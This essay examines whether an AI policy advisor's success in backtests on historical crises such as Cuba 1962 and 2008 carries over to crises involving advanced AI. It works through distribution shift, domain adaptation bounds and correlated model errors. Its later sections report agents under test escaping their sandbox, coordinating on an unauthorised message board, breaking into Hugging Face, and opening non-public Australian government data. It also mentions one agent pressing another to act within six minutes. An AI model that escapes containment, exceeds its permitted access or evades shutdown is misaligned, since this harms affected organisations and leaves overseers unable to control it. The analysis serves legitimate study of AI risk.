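# Whether success on past crises transfers to unprecedented crises involving advanced AI

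## What it means to test a strategic advisor on past crises

Governments have started to use AI systems that recommend policy to their leaders, and one way to judge whether such a system deserves trust is to test it on past crises. Suppose a rival state threatens to strike the data centre where a country's most capable AI model is being trained, because its leaders fear what the model will make possible. The country's prime minister has four days to respond, and her staff want her to consult an AI advisor. Their main evidence for it is that, using only what officials knew at the time, it would have handled thirty past crises, including Cuba in 1962 and the financial crash of 2008, better than the people in charge did. She has to decide how much that record should count.

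None of the thirty was an AI crisis, meaning a crisis in which advanced AI is a cause, a party or the thing at stake. For example, a cyber weapon that spread on its own beyond its target would be a cause, and an AI system that escaped its developer's control and resisted shutdown would be a party. In the prime minister's case AI is the thing at stake, and her situation is plausible. Ben Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes a standoff in which every state has an incentive to sabotage or strike its rivals' AI systems before any of them gains a decisive advantage. In a milder case in 2026, the White House intervened in the deployment of Mythos, an Anthropic model with apparent national security uses. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, officials had no specific legal authority to block the model and no thresholds for when they should.

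### Advisors that governments already have

A strategic advisor is an AI system that recommends courses of action to a government's leaders. A system that only finds or summarises documents for them does a different job, even if the same model could do both.

The clearest current example of a strategic advisor is in the United Arab Emirates. On 2 September 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the cabinet had begun to use a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact, review practice elsewhere and make recommendations to ministers. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with the advisor's support. The advisor is part of a larger plan to move half of government sectors, services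 and operations within two years to "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026) from the state news agency, WAM. By mid-October, projects in "strategic government work" were under development, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026). Neither outlet reports how anyone tested the cabinet's advisor before ministers began to use it.

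The United States has so far focused on wide access to general AI assistants. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a column hostile to the whole effort, describes GenAI.mil, a platform that the Department of Defense launched in December 2025 to offer commercial chatbots (Google's Gemini first, then Grok and ChatGPT) to more than three million staff. An officer could ask one for strategic advice, but the department has presented the platform as a way to make every employee more efficient. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, saw little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon.

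The Army War College (2024) came closer to a real advisor. Its "AI-enabled strategic advisor" served twenty-three two-star generals in a wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One of them asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would need to drive from a port to its objective. The system calculated about six hours and suggested ways to ease the movement, and a Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. The college also tried the system in a seminar, where William Barry, the professor who developed it, at first hid it behind a laptop and used it for his own contributions. By the third lesson the class demanded to see it. This is a small example of trust by record, since the students wanted the system in the room after watching it do well. The evidence is thin, because Barry co-wrote the account, which contains no scores, and estimating a driving time is very different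 from advising on a decision about war.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a lawyer in the US Army, argues that presidents will end up with their own AI model, made of separate agents for work such as briefing and legal analysis. He imagines Kennedy consulting one in October 1962 after hearing from his advisers. RIA Novosti's *Использование искусственного интеллекта при принятии стратегических решений* (2026), a Russian report on AI in strategic decisions, supports using AI to sort data, build scenarios and test assumptions, but not yet to decide on escalation, the use of force or irreversible steps. An advisor that only recommends formally stays within those limits, but how much protection they give depends on the people receiving the advice. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that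 automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine's output, leads commanders to defer when they should use their own judgement.

### How a backtest works

In a backtest, testers have a system advise on a past case or predict its course using only what people knew at the time, and then score the result. The system's scores over many cases make up its record.

Testers begin by choosing the cases, and their choice affects the result. Crises that officials defused early leave fewer memoirs and books, so a list of famous crises will lean towards those that officials handled badly. That makes it easier for the advisor to do better than they did. A careful tester would settle on the list before seeing how the advisor does on any of the cases.

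Next the testers choose a date. For the Cuban missile crisis, they might choose 16 October 1962, the morning Kennedy learned of the missiles, when nearly every option was open. Choosing 27 October, after a Soviet missile had shot down an American reconnaissance plane, would make the test different and harder.

Testers then give the advisor the information available at the time, and the hard part is leaving its mistakes in. DiNapoli notes that the CIA vastly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that nuclear-armed medium-range missiles had already arrived there. A fair test gives the advisor the CIA's uncorrected estimate. For forecasting, researchers have automated this step. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) describes a team whose model had no information from after mid-2023. The team cut off the model's news search at the same point, then trained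 it on thousands of forecasting questions that had closed since, so the researchers had answers that the model lacked. A model's training data may still include how a famous case ended, and a commenter under *AI forecasting bots incoming* warned that a model may pick up the ending from a search engine whose rankings reflect later events. From here on, we assume a test in which neither happens.

The testers then collect the advice in enough detail that someone could have carried it out, including which ships go where, what message goes to Moscow, and what to do if Moscow refuses. They need this detail because vague advice is hard to mark down. They also need to ask more than once, since the same model can recommend different things on different runs.

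The last step is scoring, which is much easier for predictions than for advice. The Brier score for a prediction is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the advisor gave the event and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An advisor that on 16 October gave an 80% chance that Khrushchev would announce a withdrawal within two weeks would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, because he did so on the 28th. One that gave 50% would score 0.25. The testers average these scores over all the questions.

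Advice has no such answer key. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, so nobody knows what would have followed from an air strike. When the advisor recommends what the leaders did, the testers can look up the outcome, but the advisor has done no better than the leaders. When it recommends something else, the outcome has to be estimated, perhaps by a panel of historians or by a simulation in which other players respond to the advice. The staff's claim that the advisor beat the people in charge therefore rests entirely on such estimates. Any record of this kind has that weakness, and better data will not remove it. Still, the estimates can be made carefully, and the prime minister may suppose that hers were.

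### Why a leader would want a record

If the advisor reasons better than the prime minister does, she cannot check its advice by going through the argument herself, because the argument may have flaws she cannot find. She also cannot wait for results, because she has to decide whether to follow the advice on the ultimatum before she can learn whether it was good. Goldhaber favours AI advisors and assumes they will produce good answers, yet he lists "validation" among the reasons for doubt, because it might be too hard to confirm that the answers are wise.

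Late and scarce results also affect how good the advisor is. A commenter under Goldhaber's later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, observes that AI systems learn from far more data than people need, so they become superhuman where feedback is plentiful, as in games, mathematics and coding, but lag in long-horizon strategy. An advisor's skill at coding therefore gives a leader little reason to trust its advice in a standoff.

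An advisor's loyalty also matters. Carl Shulman, who researches the social effects of advanced AI, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets back a rule that suits OpenAI may well wonder whether the advice favours the company. An advisor can also defer too much to the leader it serves. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, sees a real risk that leaders will get their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. A backtest would expose that fault only if the testers supplied the leader's opinions along with the cables and intelligence estimates.

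Users could rely less on an advisor's track record if they had other reasons to trust its advice. Shulman points out that following an argument can be easier than finding it, so a weaker AI system that users trust might cross-examine a stronger one they don't, under rules that make lying difficult. This should work best where people can verify the steps of an argument, such as a calculation or a claim about a document, and less well where the advice depends on how a frightened rival government will react.

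People may defer to AI advisors without good grounds. DiNapoli cites research by the software company SAP in which 44% of senior executives would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned, and 38% would trust AI to make business decisions for them. If leaders are going to rely on these systems anyway, a record on past crises at least gives them a basis for doing so other than fluency.

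### The argument from a record, and the trouble with time

Shulman makes his fullest case for this kind of advice using the COVID-19 pandemic. He argues that before the outbreak, sound estimates of the likely damage would have justified spending tens of billions of dollars a year on prevention. In Wuhan, AI advisors would have told local officials what to do in light of the country's interests, and officials who followed the advice would have had protection from blame. In Washington, the advisors would have shown the president that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was holding up testing, and would have identified one vaccine delay after another.

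In his pandemic example, Shulman assumes that officials, politicians and many voters already believe the advisor, and he knows how the pandemic went. The example therefore shows how useful trusted advice might be, but gives no evidence that any particular system would have offered it. Later in the interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, argues that everyone would see a model's amazing track record at forecasting and so would believe its predictions. Shulman is more guarded, replying that a great deal depends on whether the parties can verify, themselves or through people they trust, that the AI really is honest.

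He does defend checking a system on questions whose answers are known and then extending it to questions whose answers are not. One could train a model only on old data and test whether it predicts the large events that came after. One could also find the rules of reasoning that hold up wherever they can be tested, and apply them to harder questions. He thinks the result will be better than the way people handle such questions now, probably by a wide margin. He reasons that some people forecast better than others, so forecasting is a skill, and a machine could be better at it still.

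Shulman's own example shows how this can go wrong. Many people expected COVID vaccines to come slowly because earlier vaccine trials had been slow. Shulman argues that the people who expected a much faster vaccine tended to understand the situation deeply, including how mRNA vaccines differed from older types and how much more willing governments would be to hurry. An advisor with that sort of understanding might see what is new in the prime minister's crisis, but one whose thirty successes came from knowing how crises usually go might repeat the mistake of the people who relied on earlier vaccine trials.

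A live record also grows only as fast as events settle questions. This is fast enough for some questions, such as Shulman's example of predicting what will happen next year to each of a million workers, which yields a great many nearly independent results. But wars and financial crashes happen one at a time. If a country faces one serious crisis every two years, a record of thirty crises takes sixty years, and developers would have replaced the model long before then, since they do so within months.

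A transition to advanced AI may leave far less than sixty years for an advisor to build a track record. Goldhaber is most concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and progress speeds up sharply. He allows that trustworthy advisors may take too much longer to build than merely clever ones. Leaders would then face their hardest decisions before any advisor had earned much of a reputation. Rapid change could also weaken the authority of an existing record, because people whose picture of the world shifts from month to month may reject an advisor with a flawless history, much as many people now reject well-established science. Shulman's partial answer is that those already in power want results and can have AI systems that their own allies built or audited, so an advisor need not convince everybody. That helps with the public's distrust but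 not with the shortage of time.

Backtests are the natural way around the shortage. Testers can put an advisor through thirty historical crises in a matter of days and repeat the test for each new model, so the objection that records take too long applies fully only to records of live advice. But backtests are fast because they use cases that already exist, and those cases predate the transition that has put leaders in a hurry. Whether the record is useful to the prime minister now depends on transfer, meaning whether good performance on one kind of case carries over to another.

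If her staff are right about everything else, the test was clean, the scoring was careful, and the advisor handled thirty crises better than the people in charge did. What should she conclude about the ultimatum?

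## What a good past record does and does not imply

The prime minister can conclude that the advisor would have handled those thirty crises well. To conclude anything about the ultimatum she needs another premise, which her staff have left unstated. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. In thirty past crises, the advisor gave better advice than the people in charge.
2. The ultimatum resembles those crises in the ways that decide which advice is good.
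3. So the advisor will probably give better advice on the ultimatum than the people in charge would.

The staff have evidence about the thirty crises but have offered none that the ultimatum resembles them. More backtests would not provide any, because each one only adds another past case. The premise allows for differences between the ultimatum and Cuba, such as leaders now talking by video, as long as they don't change which advice would work.

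*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this point for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Even if testers know everything about the past cases and what the future cases will look like, but not the right answers to the future ones, they can work out the classifier's future accuracy only by assuming something about how the right answers will depend on the facts of each case.

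An intelligence service that receives twice as many alarming reports this year as last cannot tell from the reports alone why they increased. Alarming reports may have become more common while each is as likely as before to precede an attack, or attacks may have become more common and the extra reports reflect them. The two explanations lead to different estimates of how often the service's warning system will be right.

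The proof concerns what testers can guarantee, but in practice good performance often carries over. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes regularities that let researchers predict how accurate a neural network will be on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues offer a method that made such predictions two to four times as accurately as earlier ones. But many of these tests use shifts such as blurred or redrawn pictures, which leave the right answer unchanged, since a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Such tests are good evidence for transfer when the right answer stays the same, but the prime minister does not know whether it has.

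### Three ways the future can differ from the record

A distribution shift is any difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it will meet. How much a shift weakens the record as evidence depends on what changes.

A covariate shift changes how often each kind of situation occurs, but not the right response to each kind. Suppose the staff extend their test to forty crises, of which 32 were territorial disputes and 8 were cyberattacks, and that half of the crises in the coming decade will be cyberattacks. The test then covers the kinds of crisis the staff need, but in the wrong proportions. Proportions matter because AI systems perform better on some kinds of problem than others. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that language models' forecasting skill varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question.

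In a concept shift, the same visible facts call for a different response than before. Suppose a rival's leaders stop answering the crisis hotline. In past crises, this meant they were arguing among themselves, and the best advice was to wait. If the rival has since handed its launch decisions to an automated system, silence may mean nobody is left to persuade, and waiting could be the worst choice. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any system that learns from examples, because the examples don't show the change.

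A coverage gap is a kind of situation that appears in none of the past cases. For example, none of the forty crises involves an AI system that has copied itself to servers in a dozen countries and resists shutdown. An advisor might still handle such a crisis well by reasoning from other things it knows, but the forty cases did not test whether it can.

### What past errors imply about future errors

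Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put an upper limit on how often a system will be wrong in new conditions. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to work for a new user. In simplified form, the limit is:

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

Here h is a rule that uses the facts of a case to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a rival will carry out its threat. S stands for the past cases and T for the future ones.

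- e_S(h) is the share of past cases that the rule gets wrong, so it is 0.2 for an advisor that was right 80% of the time.
- e_T(h) is the share of future cases that the rule will get wrong, which is what the prime minister wants to know.
- d(S,T) measures how different the situations are, leaving aside the right answers. Take two rules of the type the advisor might use, and count how often they disagree with each other on past cases and on future cases. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of rules, so it lies between 0 and 1.
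- λ measures whether any single rule could work in both periods. Find the rule with the lowest total when its past and future error rates are added together. That total is λ.

If half of d is 0.15 and λ is 0.1, an advisor with a past error rate of 0.2 will have a future error rate of at most 0.45. If half of d is 0.8, the limit is 1.1, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. A large d removes the guarantee, but it does not show that the advisor will do badly.

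To estimate d, the distance between past and future crises, the staff need descriptions of future cases, but not the right answers to them. For a spam filter, a new user's inbox provides unlabeled examples of this kind, because messages arrive before anyone marks them as spam. No comparable collection exists for future AI crises. The staff could write scenarios instead, but they would then be measuring the distance between past crises and their own guesses.

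Even if real future cases were available, many would be needed, because the full theorem adds a margin that depends on the size of the samples. The simplest sort of rule sets a cut-off on one number, such as the count of troops at a border. For such a rule, with forty past cases and forty future ones, the margin at 95% confidence is above 2, which alone makes the limit useless. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take more than 40,000 cases from each period, far more than any history of crises contains. The theorem allows for the worst case, so an estimate from fewer cases may well be more accurate than this implies.

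Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on problems where λ is small, which is reasonable for spam because users mostly agree about what spam is. Concept shift makes λ larger. Suppose the hotline goes silent in a tenth of cases in both periods, and that waiting was right in the past but acting at once will be right in the future. A rule gives the same answer to the same facts, so it must be wrong about these cases in one period or the other, and λ is at least 0.1. λ can be large even when past and future situations look identical and d is zero, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also points out. Estimating λ is harder than estimating d because it requires the right answers to future cases as well as their descriptions.

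If a change affects the right response, describing the cases more fully only moves the difficulty from λ to d. Suppose the case files recorded who controls the rival's missiles. A rule could then treat a silent hotline differently when a machine controls them, and λ would fall. But no past file would contain a machine in control, so past and future cases would become easy to tell apart and d would rise. The staff would have replaced a concept shift with a coverage gap.

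### Reweighting the record

Covariate shift is the easiest of these shifts to correct. Testers weight each past case by the future share of its kind divided by the past share. Cyberattacks were 20% of the forty crises and will be 50% of those to come, so each counts 2.5 times. Territorial disputes fall from 80% to 50%, so each counts 0.625 times. If the advisor was right in 28 of the 32 territorial disputes and 4 of the 8 cyberattacks, its raw accuracy is 80%, but its reweighted accuracy is 69%.

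Reweighting leaves the testers with less evidence, because a few cases come to dominate the result. They can measure the loss with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of a case and Σ means the sum over all cases. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) explains that equal weights give the full number of cases, and putting all the weight on one case gives 1.

Suppose the staff decide that 4 of the forty crises closely resemble the ones ahead, and give those a weight of 1 and the other 36 a weight of 0.1. The weights add up to 7.6, and their squares add up to 4.36. Dividing the square of the first sum, 57.76, by the second gives about 13, so the forty crises provide about as much evidence as 13 equally relevant ones.

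If the advisor was right in 80% of forty equally relevant cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. With 13 such cases, the range is about 53% to 93%, so the staff could no longer rule out an advisor that is right only 60% of the time. The range would be even less reliable if the staff had picked this advisor because it scored best out of many. Each of the four heavily weighted cases also changes the measured success rate by 13 percentage points, so the staff's argument for the advisor could depend on how one panel of historians judged one crisis.

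Testers can make the weights more even, for example by raising each one to the power of one half. This increases the effective sample size from 13 to 31, but only by treating the 36 less relevant crises as more relevant than the staff think they are. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends describing cases by fewer features, which also increases the effective sample size. This works if the dropped features don't matter, but dropping a feature such as who controls the missiles would hide a concept shift from the staff.

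Reweighting cannot correct for a coverage gap, because there are no past cases of the missing kind to weight. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the gap either, since it is calculated only from the cases that exist. Even if seven in ten of the decisions ahead resembled none of the forty crises, the staff would still calculate an effective sample size of 13.

More recent theory defines this problem better but does not remove it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that when future cases fall outside the range of past ones, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. The paper replaces it with a measure that pairs each future case with past cases close to it. The resulting limit on future error depends on the system's output changing only gradually as the situation does, and calculating it requires future cases with known answers.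 *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes another approach, which assumes that the system makes few errors where past cases are uninformative. For the prime minister, that would mean assuming the advisor is reliable in the kinds of crisis where nobody has tested it.

### Leaders learned from the past too

The argument against the advisor applies equally to the prime minister. She and her ministers learned about crises from history and from their own careers, and none of them has handled an AI crisis either. If she rejects the advisor, someone with the same gap in experience will make the decision. The choice therefore depends on whose performance would fall more in an AI crisis.

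Suppose that the advisor was right in 80% of past cases and a leader in 60%, and that 30% of future decisions will resemble the past. The advisor is right in 80% of those, so if q is its accuracy on the unfamiliar decisions, its overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7q = 0.24 + 0.7q.

If the leader is right 60% of the time on every kind of decision, the advisor breaks even at q = 0.51. If the leader's accuracy falls to 40% on unfamiliar decisions, her overall accuracy is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the advisor breaks even at q = 0.31. In both cases, the advisor's accuracy on unfamiliar decisions can fall about 29 points more than the leader's before the advisor becomes the worse choice, because it starts 20 points ahead and keeps that lead on familiar decisions. Showing that the advisor will get worse is therefore not enough to show that the leader should ignore it.

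This reply is a good one, but the break-even point is an average over many decisions, and the prime minister has one to make. The ultimatum is probably an unfamiliar decision, so the advisor's greater accuracy on familiar ones does not help her with it. For this decision, the advisor has to be at least as accurate as she is on unfamiliar cases, which means 60% if she stays at 60%. If she can tell which decisions are familiar, she can also follow the advisor on those and use her own judgement on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 66%, compared with 60% alone. Following the advisor on every decision would reach 66% only if q were at least 0.6.

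Neither side has good evidence on whether a model's or a leader's performance drops more in unprecedented crises. Testers can measure a model's drop by fitting it to one era and scoring it on another, as researchers have done for conflict, but they can't put the same leader through two eras. There are reasons to think a leader's 60% might fall a long way. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that very good forecasters are rare and that experts often forecast poorly in their own field. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that human foresight has structural limits, because hierarchy and politics filter the information that reaches decision-makers.

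Skilled people have often beaten AI systems at forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three language models with the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting site, over 568 questions. The users did much better, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. The result also supports consulting a crowd of practised forecasters more than it supports a prime minister relying on her own judgement under a four-day ultimatum.

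*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes experiments in which language models predicted how a series of numbers would continue. Three of the most advanced models of 2024 did well on short-term forecasts, but over longer periods they expected movements to persist for too long, the same mistake human participants had made. If an AI crisis breaks an established trend, an AI advisor and a human leader may both keep expecting the trend to continue.

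The gap between people and models also varies by subject. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the relationship between human and AI forecasts shifted between topics in ways that are hard to anticipate. A 20-point lead in past crises is therefore a weak guide to the lead in a new kind of crisis, which could be larger or smaller.

One argument for the leader is that she may notice when the right option is missing. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models firms that leave their strategy to AI agents, each choosing from a very large catalogue of options. The agents learn only from the options they try. They come to predict the results of those options almost perfectly, while better options stay untried and misjudged. A human manager can restart the learning by adding an option that was not in the catalogue. But the model assumes rather than shows that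 people have this ability. It also predicts that managers will leave a profitable system alone. A prime minister whose advisor has a flawless record might likewise stop looking for options the advisor had missed.

### When the advisor's mistakes are worse than the leader's

The break-even calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but in a crisis some are worse than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on conflict in Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o never predicted an escalation in 120 cases, so it was right in 115 (96%) but missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple regression using only eleven numbers caught all five but raised about 17 false alarms. Most governments would prefer the false alarms to the missed escalations, even though GPT-4o was much more accurate overall.

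This problem is worse if the advisor becomes less accurate on unfamiliar decisions but stays just as confident. Its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happen, would then fail without any visible sign. If its confidence fell as well, the prime minister would know when to rely on her own judgement.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models can make worse forecasts when exponential growth ends suddenly. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health intervention brought them down. Each model saw the first 60 steps as unlabelled numbers and gave a range of forecasts for up to 210 steps ahead. The more capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality. When the growth was linear, with the same kind of sudden drop,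 the more capable models did better (+0.61). The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, so they gave more weight to its continuing and raised the top of their range far above what happened.

Mentioning that growth might stop did not always make forecasts more accurate. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the hyperinflation of the late 1980s, its answer mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. On COVID-19, by contrast, naming the country and the start date was enough to make the more capable models the more accurate ones again.

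In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier rule, but worse on long-range questions that asked for a full range of values. A backtest of yes-or-no questions could therefore favour the advisor that is worse at forecasting extremes. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose three of their four real-world subjects for having a broken trend. They also compared models only with each other, so the study does not show whether a leader would have done better.

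Governments that follow the same advisor can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten governments each get four decisions in ten wrong, independently of one another. All ten will be wrong together about once in ten thousand decisions. If they all follow one advisor that is wrong in only two decisions in ten, each government makes fewer mistakes, but all ten are wrong together one time in five. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the general result that a shared rule can look best to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide.

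Using advisors from different companies may not help much. In Spiro's test, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites as typical for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models will seem to fail together if some questions are simply hard, which may explain part of this agreement. The amount of agreement that counts as excessive therefore depends on the baseline a researcher chooses.

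Human advisors also share mistakes, but less often on Spiro's figures, so a cabinet is more likely to include someone who disagrees for a good reason. If five ministers are each right 60% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right 68% of the time, whereas five copies of an equally accurate advisor, all making the same mistakes, are still right only 60% of the time. The prime minister's rivals may also consult a model that makes the same mistakes as hers. If both models underrate the chance that a threat is serious, both governments may defy threats they take to be bluffs.

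## How crises involving advanced AI differ from Cold War and financial ones

The staff's argument holds only if the ultimatum resembles past crises in the ways that determine which advice is good. They can check this one feature at a time by comparing an AI crisis with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the financial crash of 2008, and labelling each difference as a covariate shift, a concept shift or a coverage gap. The label matters because the staff can correct for a covariate shift by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new one.

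No government has yet faced a full-scale AI crisis, but several small ones occurred in 2026, two of which involved AI agents.

### Two incidents in 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from beginning to end. The company did not know whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it also had not worked out which language model powered them, or whether the attackers used a company's hosted model or one that anybody can download.

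OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing its agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

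OpenAI took several days to recognise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert pointed to strange activity inside OpenAI's network. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and saw that OpenAI's agents had collected the same login credentials Hugging Face knew it had lost. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had.

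OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Its technical report records that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI took some systems offline after an outage on 4 July but resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

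The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays and worry in Canberra.

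Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thought sharing partial information was better. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

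Both incidents were small. OpenAI says the agent in Australia opened no personal health records, and neither incident led to a confrontation between governments. They are weak evidence about how a standoff between states would go, but good evidence about the first days of an AI crisis, when leaders are still trying to find out what happened. The AI column below combines them with the prime minister's ultimatum. The last two rows describe possibilities that governments have not yet faced in a crisis.

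| Feature | Cuba, 1962 | Crash of 2008 | AI crisis | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Three governments | Banks, regulators and governments | Governments, AI companies, and agents acting without orders | Coverage gap for the agents, covariate shift for the companies |
| Tempo | 13 days from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's withdrawal | Over a year of strain, then failures and rescues within days | Attack within days, discovery after days or months | Covariate shift |
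| Attribution | Photographs showed Soviet missiles | No attacker, but doubt about who held the losses | Neither victim nor developer knew at first whose agents they were | Concept shift |
| Counting and inspection | Missiles visible from the air | Losses in money, but hard to value | Copies and abilities hard to count, even for the developer | Covariate shift |
| Reversibility | Missiles went home | Banks repaid loans, but Lehman Brothers stayed bankrupt | Shutdown works if the developer controls every copy | Covariate shift, or coverage gap if a model escapes |
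| Technical knowledge | Mostly inside governments | Mostly inside banks | Mostly inside the developer | Covariate shift |
| Precedents | Berlin, Korea, Suez | 1907, 1929, 1998 | A few recent incidents | Coverage gap |
| Advisor's stake | Advisors' careers and departments | Some advisors' ties to banks | The advisor or its maker may lose from the decision | Coverage gap |
| Rival's advisor | Separate people | Separate people | Possibly the same model, or a similar one | Coverage gap |

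### Features on which past crises already vary

Very short deadlines are not unique to AI crises, although agents work so fast that the tempo looks new. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused over whether it had authority to run code on another company's system. A second agent posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave a deadline of six minutes, too little time for a prime minister to take advice. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, also had only minutes to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real.

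The slow part of an AI crisis may matter more to an advisor than the fast part. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach twelve weeks after it happened. A backtest of the Cuban missile crisis that starts on 16 October 1962 begins with the president already knowing about the missiles, so it does not test advice about a crisis that began months ago and may have spread since. Some past cases do test this, and the staff could include more of them. In 2020, for example, Russian hackers spent months inside American government networks before a private security company noticed them.

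In a crisis involving advanced AI, governments may depend on the developer for technical knowledge. Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it about the breach, and even the official investigators of the July attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using message boards since May. According to Greenblatt, the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's response. The investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is well supported, but a government can't use it to determine whether the developer now has its systems under control.

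Governments have depended on companies in earlier crises. In 2010 the United States needed BP's engineers to close the company's leaking oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and in 2008 regulators relied on banks to say what their mortgage securities were worth. An advisor's handling of those cases is useful evidence about how it would handle a crisis in which a government has to rely on an AI developer.

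Inspection is harder with AI models than with missiles. After the Cuban settlement, American planes and ships counted the missiles as Soviet ships carried them away. OpenAI had far better access to its own computers than the United States had to Cuba, and it still struggled to find every model it needed to shut down. By 23 July staff had reported that everything running on the family of models behind the attack was shut down. Six days later they found one more saved version in use. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI systems to search its records for other incidents. A rival government checking from outside whether a developer had deleted a model would have much less access.

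A few past cases also involved something that outsiders could not inspect. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments learned its extent mainly from defectors. Suppose 3 of the staff's 30 cases were of this kind, and the advisor was right in all three. An advisor that is right half the time would get all three right one time in eight. The staff can treat the difference as a covariate shift, but three cases are too few to show much.

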